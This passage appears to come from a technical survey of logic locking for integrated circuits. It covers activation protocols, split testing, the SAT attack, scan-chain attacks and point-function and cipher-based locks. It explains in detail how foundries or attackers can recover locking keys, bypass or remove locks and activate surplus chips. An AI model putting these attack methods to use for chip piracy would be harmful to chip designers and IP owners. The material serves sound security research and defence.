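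The revised scheme still depends on the chip choosing b freely and keeping it secret. Steffi Roy and colleagues warn that a foundry could use a voltage glitch or a laser to disturb the chip while it creates b, forcing b to a trivial value such as all 1s. The foundry would then know b and could calculate the scrambling key itself.

They propose oblivious transfer as a remedy. In oblivious transfer, a receiver chooses one of a sender's two messages. The receiver learns only that message, and the sender doesn't learn which one it was. In the new protocol, the designer creates two possible values of b, and the chip receives one of them without storing it in the write-once memory. The designer calculates the scrambling key for both values and checks that one of them matches the chip's. A foundry that interfered with the number would cause a mismatch.

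Steffi Roy and colleagues compared the computation required by two versions of the transfer. The first requires four exponentiations, the main calculation in Diffie–Hellman exchange, from the designer and two from the chip. The second requires eight from the designer and five from the chip, but relies on weaker mathematical assumptions to resist a cheating participant. They estimate that an ordinary 2.5 GHz processor could perform about 1,041 transfers per second with the first version and 56 with the second. Even at the slower rate, a designer could handle 10,000 chips in three minutes if each needed one transfer.

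These are calculations, not measurements from a working chip. The protocol assumes that the attacker doesn't fully know the circuit and won't pay for new masks. The assumption about masks is plausible for a foundry that wants a quick profit, but the one about the circuit is hard to accept because the foundry has the whole layout.

### Why counting activations does not count working chips

Even a flawless activation protocol can give the designer a misleading count, because some chips are defective. The foundry has to activate EPIC's chips before the factory test shows which ones work. Koushanfar's 2012 scheme also runs the ordinary tests on unlocked chips.

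Suppose the foundry makes 10,000 chips and obtains an activation code from the designer for each. It tests them and finds that 8,000 work, but it tells the designer that only 7,500 passed. It delivers those and writes off the other 2,500 as defective. The foundry now has 500 working chips unlocked with genuine codes, and the designer has no reason to look for them. The reported yield is 75 percent instead of 80, a difference the foundry could easily blame on a bad batch.

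Activation still limits the theft, because the foundry can't have more working chips than codes. Without a lock, it could run extra wafers and keep every chip on them. The designer could also demand the 2,500 rejected chips and compare their identifiers with the activation records. This would make cheating harder, but the designer can't read the identifier of a badly damaged chip, so the foundry might hand over dead chips it never activated in place of the 500 it kept.

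A more reliable method is to test the chips first and activate only the good ones. *Secure Split-Test for preventing IC piracy by untrusted foundry and assembly* (Contreras, Rahman and Tehranipoor, 2013) proposed a scheme in which the designer verifies the test results and then supplies the key that unlocks the chip. In the example, the foundry would send the results for 10,000 locked chips, and the designer would return 8,000 codes. If the foundry falsely reported 500 good chips as defective, it would receive no codes for them and they would stay locked.

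Plaza and Markov object that this kind of split testing needs a lot of infrastructure for remote testing, plus on-chip logic to scramble the test responses. The designer has to process the results for every chip, which may delay production. The foundry also needs to know which chips failed and how, because its engineers use this information to improve yield.

The scrambled responses help prevent the sale of rejects, because a foundry that can't interpret them can't tell which answers would make a defective chip look good. If the only goal is to stop overproduction, the foundry can know which chips work, as long as they are still locked when it finds out. Plaza and Markov's test-compatible lock, which gives the normal test responses with any key, would therefore be enough in the example. If the foundry reported 7,500 good chips, the designer would send 7,500 codes and the other 500 would stay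 locked. This arrangement is much cheaper, but it doesn't stop the foundry from reporting defective chips as good.

The timing of activation matters in both arrangements. If the designer activates 8,000 chips after the wafer test, and packaging normally ruins 2 percent of them, the packaging plant can plausibly report 160 losses even if some of those chips work. The designer can prevent this by activating the chips only after they have been packaged and have passed their final test, preferably at a site the foundry doesn't control.

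Later split-test schemes address more of the supply chain. *CSST* (Rahman, Forte and colleagues, 2014) aims to stop both the foundry and the assembly plant from distributing unlicensed or rejected chips. *An On-Chip Dynamically Obfuscated Wrapper for Protecting Supply Chain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) combines a split test with a wrapper that obscures test access. The scheme protects both the companies that license out circuit blocks and the company that combines those blocks into a chip.

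Block suppliers often earn a royalty for each chip sold, so they also need to know how many chips are made. Alkabani and Koushanfar suggested that each supplier put its own lock inside its block. Koushanfar's survey describes a version in which a trusted third party receives the identifiers of the finished chips, collects the codes from all the suppliers, and passes them on. The royalty count would then no longer depend on the chip designer's own report. But a chip with blocks from ten suppliers might need ten codes, and a supplier that went out of business could leave later chips locked.

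Plaza and Markov reported that in late 2013 large suppliers of chip-design software began exploring business opportunities in fighting chip piracy. Commercial key provisioning is a simpler form of control, in which equipment on the production line writes a secret key into each chip and logs the operation. The log shows how many keys were written, but the number of working chips may differ. A surplus chip without a key can't prove its identity to a server or decrypt software meant for genuine chips, but its main circuits still compute correctly unless the designer has made them depend on the key.

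## How the SAT attack recovers a key

The SAT attack works out the internal key from the chip's behavior, so it bypasses the activation messages that protect the key on its way from the designer to the chip. The attacker needs the netlist of the locked circuit and an oracle, which is a working chip they can try inputs on. The memory that holds the key is supposed to resist reading, so the attacker only observes the chip's outputs.

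A foundry has the netlist from the start, but it may have trouble getting a working chip. El Massad, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Logic Locking for Secure Outsourced Chip Fabrication* (2017) that a foundry can't buy chips made for a government agency, or any chip still in its first production run. This obstacle is much smaller under EPIC, where the foundry activates chips to test them and so has a working chip as soon as the designer answers its first request.

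### Why the problem looked too hard for a solver

A SAT solver is a program that finds values that make a logical formula true, or proves that none exist. Circuits are easy to turn into such formulas. Each wire becomes a variable, and each gate becomes a few clauses, short conditions that must all hold. For an AND gate with inputs p and q and output r, the clauses are

(NOT p OR NOT q OR r), (p OR NOT r), (q OR NOT r).

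EPIC's designers thought that a SAT solver alone would not be enough to find the key. A solver can answer whether some key gives the right outputs for a particular list of inputs. But the correct key has to work for all of them:

there is a key k such that, for every input x, g(x, k) = f(x).

To write this as one ordinary formula, the attacker would need a separate copy of the circuit for every possible input, along with the correct output for that input. A circuit with 64 inputs would need about 1.8 × 10^19 copies.

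In *Evaluating the security of logic encryption algorithms*, Subramanyan, Ray and Malik (2015) avoided this by adding one input at a time. They found that a few carefully chosen inputs are usually enough. El Massad and colleagues report that three of their own group devised the same attack at about the same time and used it on camouflaged chips, whose gates are built to look alike under a microscope.

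### Adding one input at a time

The attack runs in a loop:

1. The attacker models two copies of the locked circuit, which share an input x but have separate keys, kA and kB. The solver looks for values of x, kA and kB that make the two outputs differ. Such an x is a distinguishing input.
2. The attacker applies x to the oracle and records the correct output, y.
3. The attacker adds the constraints g(x, kA) = y and g(x, kB) = y to the formula. From then on, the solver considers only keys that give the right output for this input.
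4. The attacker repeats these steps until the solver proves that no distinguishing input is left, and then asks it for any key that satisfies all the constraints.

The formula therefore grows with the number of inputs the attacker has tried, not with the number that exist.

The final key must work. A key is a candidate if it gives the right output for every input tried so far, so the correct key k* is always a candidate. Each pass removes at least one other candidate, because kA and kB give different outputs for x and at most one of those can match the oracle. The number of keys is finite, so the loop must end, and when it does, all remaining candidates give the same output for every input. Since k* is one of them, any remaining candidate k satisfies g(x, k) = g(x, k*) = f(x) for every x, so k makes the locked circuit behave exactly like the original.

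More than one key may remain, for example when two XOR key gates in a row cancel each other. The attacker can use any of the remaining keys.

The proof assumes that the attacker's model matches the chip and that the recorded inputs are the ones the logic actually received. Some defenses target the second assumption. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the attack is quick. If every query removed only one wrong key, an n-bit key could take 2^n − 1 queries, and researchers later designed locks to come close to this limit. Even a single search for a distinguishing input can be very slow in the worst case, though solvers often do well on real circuits.

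### A run on the small circuit

The example circuit with two key gates computes

y = ((a AND b) XOR k1) OR (c XNOR k2),

and the original computes (a AND b) OR c. Suppose the solver first proposes the input 110, for which the keys 00 and 11 give different outputs. The oracle's output is 1. With these values filled in, the constraint becomes

(NOT k1) OR (NOT k2) = 1,

which rules out the key 11. The solver then proposes 000, for which the keys 00 and 01 differ. The oracle's output is 0, so

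k1 OR (NOT k2) = 0.

An OR gate outputs 0 only if both its inputs are 0, so k1 must be 0 and k2 must be 1.

| Solver query | Distinguishing input (a b c) | Oracle output | Keys left (k1 k2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 00, 01, 10, 11 |
| 1 | 1 1 0 | 1 | 00, 01, 10 |
| 2 | 0 0 0 | 0 | 01 |
| 3 | None exists | | 01 |

If the solver had proposed 000 first, the attacker would have needed only that one input. But the attacker could not have known this in advance, because every input to this circuit separates one key from the other three, and the oracle's answer determines whether the one or the three are ruled out.

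In larger circuits, some inputs can be expected to reveal more about the key than others. In *A Version Space Approach for Digital Circuit Analysis*, Thornton (2026) measures progress by the base-2 logarithm of the number of keys left, which in the example falls from 2 bits to 1.58 and then to 0. Thornton's method counts the remaining keys exactly, so an attacker can choose the input whose output is hardest to predict and learn the most from it on average. The basic attack instead uses whatever distinguishing input the solver finds.

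### What the attack broke

Subramanyan and colleagues attacked 441 circuits locked with six published methods and recovered the keys of 418, or 95 percent. All six methods were vulnerable. The team also described a second algorithm that can recover some of the key bits when the full attack fails.

*Complexity Analysis of the SAT Attack on Logic Locking* (Zhong and Guin, 2022) lists EPIC's random placement, interfering key gates, fault-analysis placement and lookup tables among the methods the attack defeated. It also reports that, on circuits from the 2015 study, the attack found a 192-bit key in 76 rounds and a 231-bit key in 55. Each round is one search for a distinguishing input, and the count includes the last search, which finds none.

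*On Designing Secure and Robust Scan Chain for Protecting Obfuscated Logic* (2020) says the attack takes "seconds to minutes", while *Anti SAT*, which proposes a defense, says it breaks most earlier methods within a few hours. The difference would hardly matter to a foundry, which has months to work on a design. *Threats on Logic Locking* (2019) concludes that the attack broke every locking technique proposed before the attack. That conclusion is reasonable for the techniques, although the attack did not break 23 of the circuits in the 2015 test.

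A later test confirmed that the attack doesn't need special equipment. *Experimental Evaluation of SAT Attack on Logic Locking* (2024) used an ordinary PC with 8 GB of memory to attack 11 small circuits from ISCAS '85, a standard benchmark set, for up to 1,000 seconds each. With key gates equal to 5 percent of each circuit's gates, the attack unlocked 10 of the 11, and 100 oracle queries were enough for all 10. On the circuit c3540, it also recovered longer keys, up to 334 bits. Trying every value of the shortest key tested on that circuit, which had 83 bits, would take about 300 million years at a billion values per second.

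These benchmarks are tiny compared with a modern processor, and according to the 2024 study, solvers can handle only circuits of limited complexity. That limit gives a designer some protection, but not much if the lock covers only a small block, because the attacker can leave out any logic that the key doesn't affect.

### What makes a lock easy or hard

Each oracle output gives the attacker an equation that the key bits must satisfy, and some equations eliminate far more keys than others. Zhong and Guin illustrate this with a circuit that has a 4-bit key and an OR gate at its output. For the first distinguishing input, the correct output was 1. Three combinations of inputs to the OR gate could have produced it, so the attacker could rule out only 2 of the 16 keys. For the next distinguishing input, the correct output was 0, which required both OR inputs to be 0. The solver could then treat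 the logic behind each OR input as a separate problem, and this output eliminated all 13 remaining wrong keys.

An AND gate has the same effect when its output is 1. Such splits are one reason a long key can have a short effective length.

Circuits with many outputs also help the attacker, because one query can reveal the effects of several key bits at once. In another example from Zhong and Guin, recovering a 3-bit key took three queries when the circuit had one output and two when it had two outputs. They found a similar pattern in the benchmarks. The table compares whole circuits with the largest part of each that feeds a single output.

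| Circuit | Outputs | Key bits, whole circuit | Rounds | Key bits, one output | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c432 | 7 | 80 | 24 | 21 | 27 |
| c880 | 32 | 192 | 76 | 50 | 80 |
| c1355 | 32 | 137 | 29 | 17 | 33 |
| c1908 | 25 | 220 | 110 | 92 | 123 |
| c3540 | 22 | 167 | 40 | 58 | 40 |
| c5315 | 123 | 231 | 55 | 78 | 60 |

In a similar number of rounds, the attack recovered 2.4 to 8 times as many key bits from the whole circuit. *Experimental Evaluation of SAT Attack on Logic Locking* concludes nearly the opposite, that more inputs and outputs make the attack slower. Its main example is c2670, which was harder to unlock than the next two larger circuits. But those circuits differ in many other ways, so the comparison within a single circuit is better evidence.

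Doubling a key's length squares the number of possible keys, but it only roughly doubled the number of rounds the attack needed in Zhong and Guin's tests. In the single-output circuits, each extra key bit added between about 0.7 and 6.4 rounds on average. A longer key sometimes took fewer rounds to find. One part of c432 took 138 rounds with a 76-bit key but 98 after they added one more bit, probably because the solver happened to find inputs that ruled out more wrong keys.

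This linear growth is only an observed pattern in small circuits with XOR and XNOR key gates. Zhong and Guin themselves describe later locks that take the ordinary attack exponentially many rounds to break, so they overstate the pattern when they write that the attack can break any locking scheme in a number of rounds linear in the key length.

The number of rounds is also a poor guide to how long each one takes. Multipliers are notoriously hard for SAT solvers, and Subramanyan and colleagues left the multiplier benchmark c6288 out of their analysis. Zhong and Guin locked its largest single-output part with one key bit. The solver found the only input it needed in 0.09 seconds, then took 86 seconds to prove that there were no others. With a 55-bit key, it took 57 seconds to find all the inputs and 1,132 seconds to complete the final proof.

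An attacker could often do without proof that every wrong key has been ruled out. The constraints already exclude all wrong keys by the time the last search begins, so any key the solver returns will work. The attacker doesn't know this yet, but can stop the search and compare the unlocked model with the oracle on many random inputs. A multiplier therefore delays the proof that a key is correct more than it delays finding a working key.

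*Late Breaking Results* (2024) divides defenses against the SAT attack into those that require more distinguishing inputs and those that make each one harder to find. Zhong and Guin favor the second approach, and suggest that designers try to make every round of the attack as slow as the last round on the c6288 benchmark circuit.

### Why the attacker needs the test circuitry

The attack described so far applies to circuits whose outputs depend only on their current inputs. A real chip also has flip-flops, and an attacker who can't see or set their values has a much harder problem, because the same input can give different outputs at different times.

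The scan chain removes this difficulty. In test mode, it connects the flip-flops in a line, so a tester can shift in any values, run the chip for one clock cycle, and shift the results out. The attacker can then treat the flip-flops as extra inputs and outputs. This splits the chip into blocks of memoryless logic, which the SAT attack can handle.

Without the scan chain, the attacker sees only the chip's ordinary inputs and outputs. The attacker can still model, say, 20 clock ticks as 20 copies of the logic joined end to end, and look for a sequence of inputs that distinguishes two keys. But the formula grows with every tick, and a wrong key bit may take many ticks to affect an output. *ScanSAT* (Alrahis, Yasin and colleagues, 2019) describes such attacks as quite limited and says they don't scale well. Restricting the scan chain, either by scrambling the data that passes through it or by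 blocking access, therefore seems a natural way to protect a locked chip.

### Scrambled scan chains

In one type of scan lock, the designer puts XOR gates between some of the flip-flops and connects each gate to one bit of a second secret key, the scan key. A bit that passes through an odd number of gates whose key bit is 1 arrives inverted. Results can also be inverted on the way out. Alrahis and colleagues give an example with six flip-flops and the scan key 111, in which three flip-flops receive inverted bits. Other designs use multiplexers to change the order of the flip-flops. The designer, who knows the scan key, can prepare test data that accounts for the scrambling, so a test house can use the data without learning what the logic receives.

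This defeats the basic SAT attack because the attacker records the wrong inputs and outputs. Alrahis and colleagues tried the attack on a circuit with three flip-flops, a 3-bit logic key and a 2-bit scan key. The recorded data contradicted every possible logic key, so the solver reported no solution.

The attacker can fix this by adding the scrambling to the model. The netlist shows where the XOR gates are, and only their key bits are unknown. If a_i is the bit the attacker intends for flip-flop i, the bit that arrives is

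a'_i = a_i XOR L(k, i),

where L(k, i) is the XOR of all the scan-key bits between the chain's entrance and that flip-flop. A similar equation describes the way out. With these equations in place, the scan lock is just another set of key gates around the logic, and the SAT attack can recover both keys together. ScanSAT, the attack that Alrahis and colleagues built on this idea, succeeded every time against the scan locks they tested. It doesn't apply to designs that block access to the chain instead of scrambling it.

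Some scan locks have simpler weaknesses. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019) reports that several are open to reset or flushing attacks. For example, if an attacker can reset all the flip-flops to 0 and then shift out their contents, each 1 means there is an odd number of inversions between the flip-flop it came from and the exit. The attacker can compare the results for neighboring flip-flops to find the key bits between them.

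Designers responded with scan keys that change over time. In one such scheme, a small circuit called a linear-feedback shift register starts from a secret seed and produces a new key after every p test inputs. The attacker has to learn p first. Alrahis and colleagues apply the same input repeatedly until the output changes, which indicates a new key. They repeat this with other inputs in case a new key leaves the output for the first input unchanged.

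Each key may now expire before the attacker finds it, but every key is a known combination of the same seed bits. The attacker can therefore solve for the seed instead, combining what each key reveals about it. In an example with a 5-bit seed and a new key for every test input, the first input revealed two bits of the seed and the second revealed the other three. The attacker could then compute every later key.

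*DynUnlock* (2020) extended the attack to the remaining schemes with changing keys, including the one it considered the most secure. According to the paper, the extended attack can break all scan-locking defenses. This series of attacks suggests that changing the key adds little security if a simple, visible circuit generates it.

### Blocked scan chains

Blocking the scan chain avoids the weakness that ScanSAT exploits, because the attacker gets no scrambled data to analyze. But the block has to cover every route through which key-dependent values can leave the chip. Limaye, Sengupta and colleagues (2019), in *Is Robust Design-for-Security Robust Enough?*, attacked a leading design of this kind and recovered about 95 percent of the key bits on average, and nearly all in most cases.

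The missing bits may not provide much protection. Suppose an attacker has a 128-bit key with six wrong bits and doesn't know which they are. There are about 5.4 billion ways to choose six bits out of 128. At a million trials per second, the attacker could check them all in about an hour and a half, given enough correct outputs to test each candidate key against.

Limaye and colleagues proposed a repaired design that increased chip area by about 1.65 percent on average, compared with 5.15 percent for the one they broke, and kept test coverage at about 99.88 percent. They say it withstands all attacks on logic locking, but the design they broke was also supposed to stop any attack that relied on scan access. Blocking the scan chain probably still makes an attack harder, since the attacker has to find a leak or model many clock cycles. It would be unwise to combine it with a logic lock that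 fails as soon as an attacker gains scan access.

### What the internal key is worth to a foundry

Once a foundry has the internal key, it can replace the key inputs in the netlist with fixed values and let design software simplify the result. This gives it a working version of the original design to study or sell, so the lock no longer protects against design theft.

A foundry that recovers the key may also be able to activate surplus chips, depending on how the chips receive the key. In the simplest form of logic locking, the designer loads the same bare key into every chip's memory. If the foundry can write to that memory, it can use the recovered key to unlock every chip it makes.

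EPIC is harder to defeat, because each activation code needs a signature made with the designer's private master key. The SAT attack gives no information about the master key, because that key has no effect on the locked logic. A foundry couldn't use the attack to exploit the flaw in EPIC's original protocol either, because that requires a signed copy of the internal key and the attack produces only the unsigned bits. Surplus chips made from the designer's unchanged masks would therefore stay locked.

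The foundry's remaining option is to change the chip by making new masks with the correct key wired in, which El Massad and colleagues consider easily within its abilities. These chips would work without an activation code, so they would not appear in the designer's activation records.

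## Locks built to resist the SAT attack

The SAT attack is fast because one query can rule out a large share of the wrong keys. In 2016, *SARLock* (by Yasin, Mazumdar and colleagues) and the first version of *Anti SAT* each proposed a lock that makes this share as small as possible. Both are point-function locks, which rely on a circuit that reacts to a single input pattern.

### One wrong output per wrong key

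SARLock compares the circuit's inputs with the key bits and flips an output if they match, unless the key is correct. A wrong key therefore produces a wrong output for only one input pattern, the one that equals the key.

Suppose the designer locks the three-input example circuit this way and chooses 110 as the key. The wrong key 000 fails only for the input 000, the wrong key 001 only for the input 001, and so on. Each oracle query therefore rules out at most one wrong key, so the attacker needs seven queries to rule out all seven. With a 64-bit key, the attacker needs 2^64 − 1 queries, or about 1.8 × 10^19. At a million queries per second, that would take 585,000 years.

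Anti-SAT gets the same result from two blocks, each with its own half of the key. The blocks' combined output is 0 for every input if the halves correspond correctly; otherwise it is 1 for a single input, which flips the value on a wire in the original circuit. The key has to be twice as long as SARLock's to force the attack to make the same number of queries.

### A wrong key that almost works

These locks resist the SAT attack because wrong keys rarely cause errors. With a wrong 64-bit key, a SARLock chip fails for one input in 1.8 × 10^19. If the locked block received a billion random inputs a second, it would produce a wrong output about once every 585 years. Real inputs aren't random, so a key that matched a common input would cause more errors, but the foundry could choose a different key.

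Such a lock does little to prevent overproduction, since customers would probably never notice that a surplus chip had the wrong key. The foundry might not even have to enter a key. EPIC's signature check stops the foundry from loading a key of its choice, but an unactivated chip's key memory still holds some bits, and almost any bits would work as a key. The designer would need a separate circuit to keep an unactivated chip switched off.

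Making wrong keys fail more often brings back the original problem. Suppose that every wrong key gives a wrong output for at least a share ε of all inputs. A random query then rules out each wrong key with a probability of at least ε. If there are N wrong keys, the expected number left after q random queries is at most

N × (1 − ε)^q.

With a 64-bit key, if each wrong key corrupts the output for a fraction ε of inputs, the expected number of wrong keys that survive random queries falls below one after 64 queries when ε is 50 percent. This takes about 4,400 queries when ε is 1 percent and about 44 million when it is one in a million, which a fast tester could finish in a minute. *Robust and Attack Resilient Logic Locking with a High Application-Level Impact* (Liu, Zuzak and colleagues, 2021) proves that every logic lock must trade output corruption against SAT resistance.

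The calculation above counts only queries, not the work of finding a key that fits the answers. If that work were hard enough, a lock could produce frequent errors under wrong keys and still be secure. The cipher-based locks described below aim to do this.

### Approximating, bypassing and removing the lock

Designers first tried to make wrong keys cause frequent errors by combining a point-function lock with ordinary key gates. Approximate attacks separate the two. AppSAT runs the SAT attack but stops once a key's estimated error rate falls below a chosen limit, according to *Evaluating Structural and SAT Attack Resilience in Cryptographic Dynamic Logic Locking*. By then, the queries have typically settled the ordinary key bits, and any bits still wrong belong to the point function. A similar attack, Double DIP, looks for inputs that rule out at least two wrong keys at once. *SAT‐based Bit‐flipping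 Attack on Logic Encryptions* describes an attack that flips key bits to sort them into ordinary and point-function bits, then attacks each group separately.

In a bypass attack, the attacker picks any wrong key, finds the few inputs for which it gives the wrong output, and adds a small circuit that recognizes these inputs and flips the output back. A removal attack cuts out the lock, which the attacker can find by looking for a wire whose value hardly ever changes. A comparator with 64 inputs outputs 1 for only one pattern, so its output wire is almost always 0, which is unusual in ordinary logic. Liu and colleagues note that Anti-SAT is especially vulnerable, because replacing its output with a constant 0 restores the original circuit.

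A foundry would need new masks to bypass or remove the lock, but an approximate key works with the designer's own masks, as long as the foundry can load it.

The 2017 revision of *Anti SAT* added ways to hide the block from removal attacks. It proved that these additions don't weaken the block's resistance to the SAT attack, but not that they keep the block hidden. CAS-Lock, proposed in 2019, kept Anti-SAT's two-part structure but mixed AND and OR gates inside each part, so that wrong keys could produce wrong outputs for more inputs. CAS-Lock was also broken. *Security Analysis for SCONE Logic Locking* (Saha, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026) lists attacks on it and its variants that exploited distinguishing inputs or traces of the lock in the netlist.

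### Deleting part of the function

If an attacker removes SARLock or Anti-SAT, the complete original circuit remains. TTLock avoids this by changing the original circuit before it goes to the foundry. The designer picks one input pattern and alters the logic so that it gives the wrong output for that pattern. A second circuit, the restore unit, compares the inputs with the key and flips the output when they match. If the key equals the chosen pattern, the flip corrects the wrong output.

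*Functional Analysis Attacks on Logic Locking* (Sirone and Subramanyan, 2018) gives a small example. The original circuit outputs 1 if at least two of a, b and c are 1, or if d is 1. The designer protects the pattern a = 1, b = 0, c = 0, d = 1 by altering the circuit to output 0 for it instead of the correct 1. The key 1001 makes the restore unit flip this output back to 1. The key 0000 leaves the error at 1001 in place and adds another at 0000, so the circuit is wrong for two of the 16 inputs.

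An attacker who removes the restore unit now gets a slightly wrong circuit. But if the protected pattern has 64 bits, the circuit is wrong for only one input in 1.8 × 10^19, so a foundry could sell that chip as easily as one with a wrong SARLock key.

Stripped-functionality logic locking (SFLL) extends the idea to more inputs. One version, SFLL-HD, protects every pattern that differs from the key in exactly h bits. With the key 1001 and h = 1, these are 0001, 1101, 1011 and 1000. Another version, SFLL-flex, lets the designer choose c patterns, each of which fixes k input bits and leaves the others free. Liu and colleagues give its two main properties:

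error rate of a wrong key = c × 2^−k,

chance that the SAT attack succeeds within q queries = q × 2^(⌈log2 c⌉ − k).

The brackets mean rounding up. When c is a power of two, the chance of success is q times the error rate. The attack therefore breaks a lock within about a million queries if wrong keys fail for one input in a million, and within 128 queries if they fail for one input in 128, however long the key is.

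The second formula gives a probability because the attacker may query a protected pattern by chance. In TTLock, only the correct key restores the output for the protected pattern, so querying that pattern once rules out every wrong key. *Toward Efficient Evaluation of Logic Encryption Schemes* points out that the usual models assume the solver picks inputs uniformly at random and that querying one protected pattern ends the attack. The second assumption generally fails for SFLL-HD when h is neither 0 nor the key length.

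In *Provably-Secure Logic Locking* (2017), SFLL's designers also describe a chip they had made, an ARM Cortex-M0 (a small processor for microcontrollers) locked with SFLL and manufactured in a 65-nanometer process. This showed that a foundry could build the lock into a working product.

Liu and colleagues tested whether SFLL could make a processor useless without its key. They simulated an 80386 processor with a locked multiplier, running nine general programs and image-recognition tasks on five datasets. No setting gave both strong resistance to the SAT attack and serious errors in the programs. The image-recognition tasks were harder to protect because neural networks tolerate small arithmetic errors. AI chips spend most of their time multiplying numbers for such networks, so a lock that rarely causes errors protects them especially poorly.

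Strong Anti-SAT, proposed by Liu and colleagues, concentrates the errors on inputs that matter to real programs. They prove that the number of queries a SAT attack needs still grows exponentially with the key length. However, an attacker could record the inputs that programs use and query those first. The remaining keys might still give wrong outputs on other inputs, but they would seldom fail in the programs a customer runs. Assessments of the lock's overhead also differ. Liu and colleagues found that a removal-resistant version had about the same overhead as SFLL, while *SubLock* (2024) lists significantly higher overhead among the approach's drawbacks.

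### Reading the key from the circuit

In TTLock and SFLL-HD, the correct key is built into the gates in the altered logic that recognize the protected pattern, so the designer can't choose a different key without changing those gates. Sirone and Subramanyan realized that an attacker could find the gates and read the key from them.

The FALL attack first looks for gates that compare an input with a key bit, to find the inputs the lock uses. It then searches for a gate that depends on the same inputs and behaves like a pattern detector. In the example, this gate outputs 1 only for the input 1001. Changing a from 0 to 1 can switch the gate on but never off, so the first key bit is 1. Changing b from 0 to 1 can only switch it off, so the second key bit is 0. A SAT solver can check this for each input. SFLL-HD needs more complex tests because its detector responds to many patterns.

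FALL defeated 65 of 80 locked benchmark circuits. In 58 of the 65, it produced a single candidate key, so the attacker needed no working chip. For the other cases, Sirone and Subramanyan added a step called key confirmation, which uses a working chip to find the correct key on a short list or show that the list doesn't contain it. Key confirmation succeeded on every circuit they examined, including ones that resist the SAT attack.

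Zhong and Guin found another attack that needs no working chip. With the correct key, the restore unit computes the same function as the gates that alter the original output. An attacker who can isolate the restore unit and those gates can therefore run the SAT attack on the restore unit, using the gates as the oracle. Design software blends the gates into the surrounding logic, so the attacker may have to try several candidate circuits.

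A more recent structural attack, KRATT, traces the protected pattern through the netlist. *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (Aksoy, Munir and Akleylek, 2026) tests it on four benchmark circuits with 128 key bits each and compares it with the SAT attack on older locks. Every attack succeeded, and the table gives the times in seconds.

| Circuit | XOR/XNOR gates, SAT attack | Lookup tables, SAT attack | Anti-SAT, KRATT | TTLock, KRATT |
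|---|---|---|---|---|
| b20_C | 19 | 23 | 23 | 147 |
| b22_C | 47 | 48 | 39 | 219 |
| b17_C | 63 | 40 | 59 | 398 |
| b19_C | 3,270 | 5,034 | 414 | 21,845 |

Anti-SAT was designed to require an extremely large number of queries, but it took no longer to break than ordinary XOR gates on three of the four circuits, and only four seconds longer on the fourth. TTLock did better, but the longest attack on it took just over six hours.

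Two other versions of SFLL lasted longer. When *Protect Your Chip Design Intellectual Property* (2019) appeared, nobody had demonstrated an attack on SFLL-fault, which removes logic instead of adding a pattern detector. SFLL-flex can be built the same way, but Liu and colleagues describe an attack that looks for inputs where flipping one bit is unusually likely to change the output. A deleted pattern often stands out because its output differs from its neighbors' outputs. The designer can choose patterns that don't stand out, but that leaves fewer to choose from.

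*ObfusLock* identifies practical problems with removing logic. Finding every input affected by the removal takes several hours for a circuit of a few thousand gates. The key also grows with the number of protected patterns, so the designer can protect only a few. The paper also reports that attackers can now detect almost all of the stripping methods proposed so far, because design software leaves so little redundancy in a netlist that a deliberate change is visible.

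### Making every query hard

The other way to resist the SAT attack is to slow down the solver. A designer can do this with a routing network, a grid of switches in which the key decides which incoming wire connects to which outgoing one. The solver has to process many layers of switches at once. Liu and colleagues say that such networks, like full ciphers, usually take up too much area to be practical. Embedded FPGAs also rely partly on slowing the solver.

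Cyclic locks have lower overhead. They add feedback loops, which the SAT attack's standard formula can't represent properly because a signal in a loop depends on itself. The CycSAT attack solved this by adding conditions that exclude keys which leave harmful loops in place. Designers have since proposed revised cyclic locks, including LoopLock 2.0.

Ciphers are a more promising source of difficulty, since cryptographers have tried for decades to break the best ones. A 2016 scheme feeds the key into a circuit that encrypts a fixed message with the standard cipher AES. The 128 output bits control ordinary XOR and XNOR key gates. A wrong key changes about half of these bits, so it should cause frequent errors. Finding the correct key from the output bits means breaking AES.

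Aksoy and colleagues showed that an attacker can recover the design without finding the AES key. The cipher's output wires are easy to find because they depend only on the key, while the gates they feed also depend on ordinary inputs. The attacker cuts these wires, treats them as 128 unknown key bits, and runs the SAT attack on the rest of the circuit. This recovered the original design of all four test circuits in 3.4 to 11.4 hours. A further attempt to calculate the AES key did not succeed within the three-day limit.

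Aksoy and colleagues conclude that the scheme can "prevent overproduction, but not piracy". This is right for overproduction in the strict sense, because a chip made from the designer's masks can be unlocked only with the cipher's input key, and the foundry learns only the correct output bits. With new masks, the foundry could wire in those bits and leave out the cipher.

The AES circuit made one small benchmark 24 times larger and the largest one 2.6 times larger. It would add proportionally less to a large chip because the cipher's size is fixed. The cipher occupied about 0.24 square millimeters in a 65-nanometer process, while a big AI chip measures several hundred square millimeters.

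Another cipher-based lock uses Trivium to hide the protected patterns and made the same small benchmark 123 times larger. None of the attacks that Aksoy and colleagues could apply to it found the key within three days, but they didn't develop a removal attack for it. LoPher hides gates inside the rounds of another cipher, PRESENT. Karn and colleagues report that it hid fewer than ten gates in every experiment, despite significant overhead. A group that included two of LoPher's designers later broke it by measuring the chip's power use, which solver-based security arguments don't cover.

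### New schemes and attacks in 2025 and 2026

Aksoy and colleagues propose a lock that combines TTLock with a small cipher. The cipher takes the secret key and a fixed message and outputs TTLock's protected pattern. An attacker who reads the pattern from the altered circuit still can't calculate the key. Lookup tables hide the connections between the cipher and the restore unit.

With the smallest cipher, a version of SIMON, the lock increased the area of the test circuits by 1.6 to 106.1 percent, and no attack succeeded within three days. However, this cipher's output has only 32 bits. Aksoy and colleagues accept that an attacker might extract the altered circuit. The attacker could then find the one pattern that needs correcting by comparing that circuit with a working chip for all 4.3 billion patterns of the 32 protected inputs, which would take 72 minutes at a million comparisons per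 second. Versions with 64-bit and 128-bit outputs rule out this search and increased the area of the largest circuit by 11 to 33 percent.

All versions share TTLock's weakness against overproduction. The cipher protects the key very well, but a wrong cipher key still leaves nearly every output correct. Wrong contents in the lookup tables might cause more errors, but a foundry could use simulation to search for contents that keep the restore unit from changing the output.

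SCONE (2025) builds on SFLL by adding m extra inputs to a circuit with n inputs. Each extra input is the XOR of some of the original ones. SCONE's designers argued that this raises brute-force complexity from 2^n to 2^(n+m). Saha and colleagues proved that it doesn't, because the original inputs completely determine the extra ones. For example, if a circuit has inputs x1, x2 and x3, adding x1 XOR x2 and x2 XOR x3 gives it five inputs, but only eight of the 32 combinations can occur.

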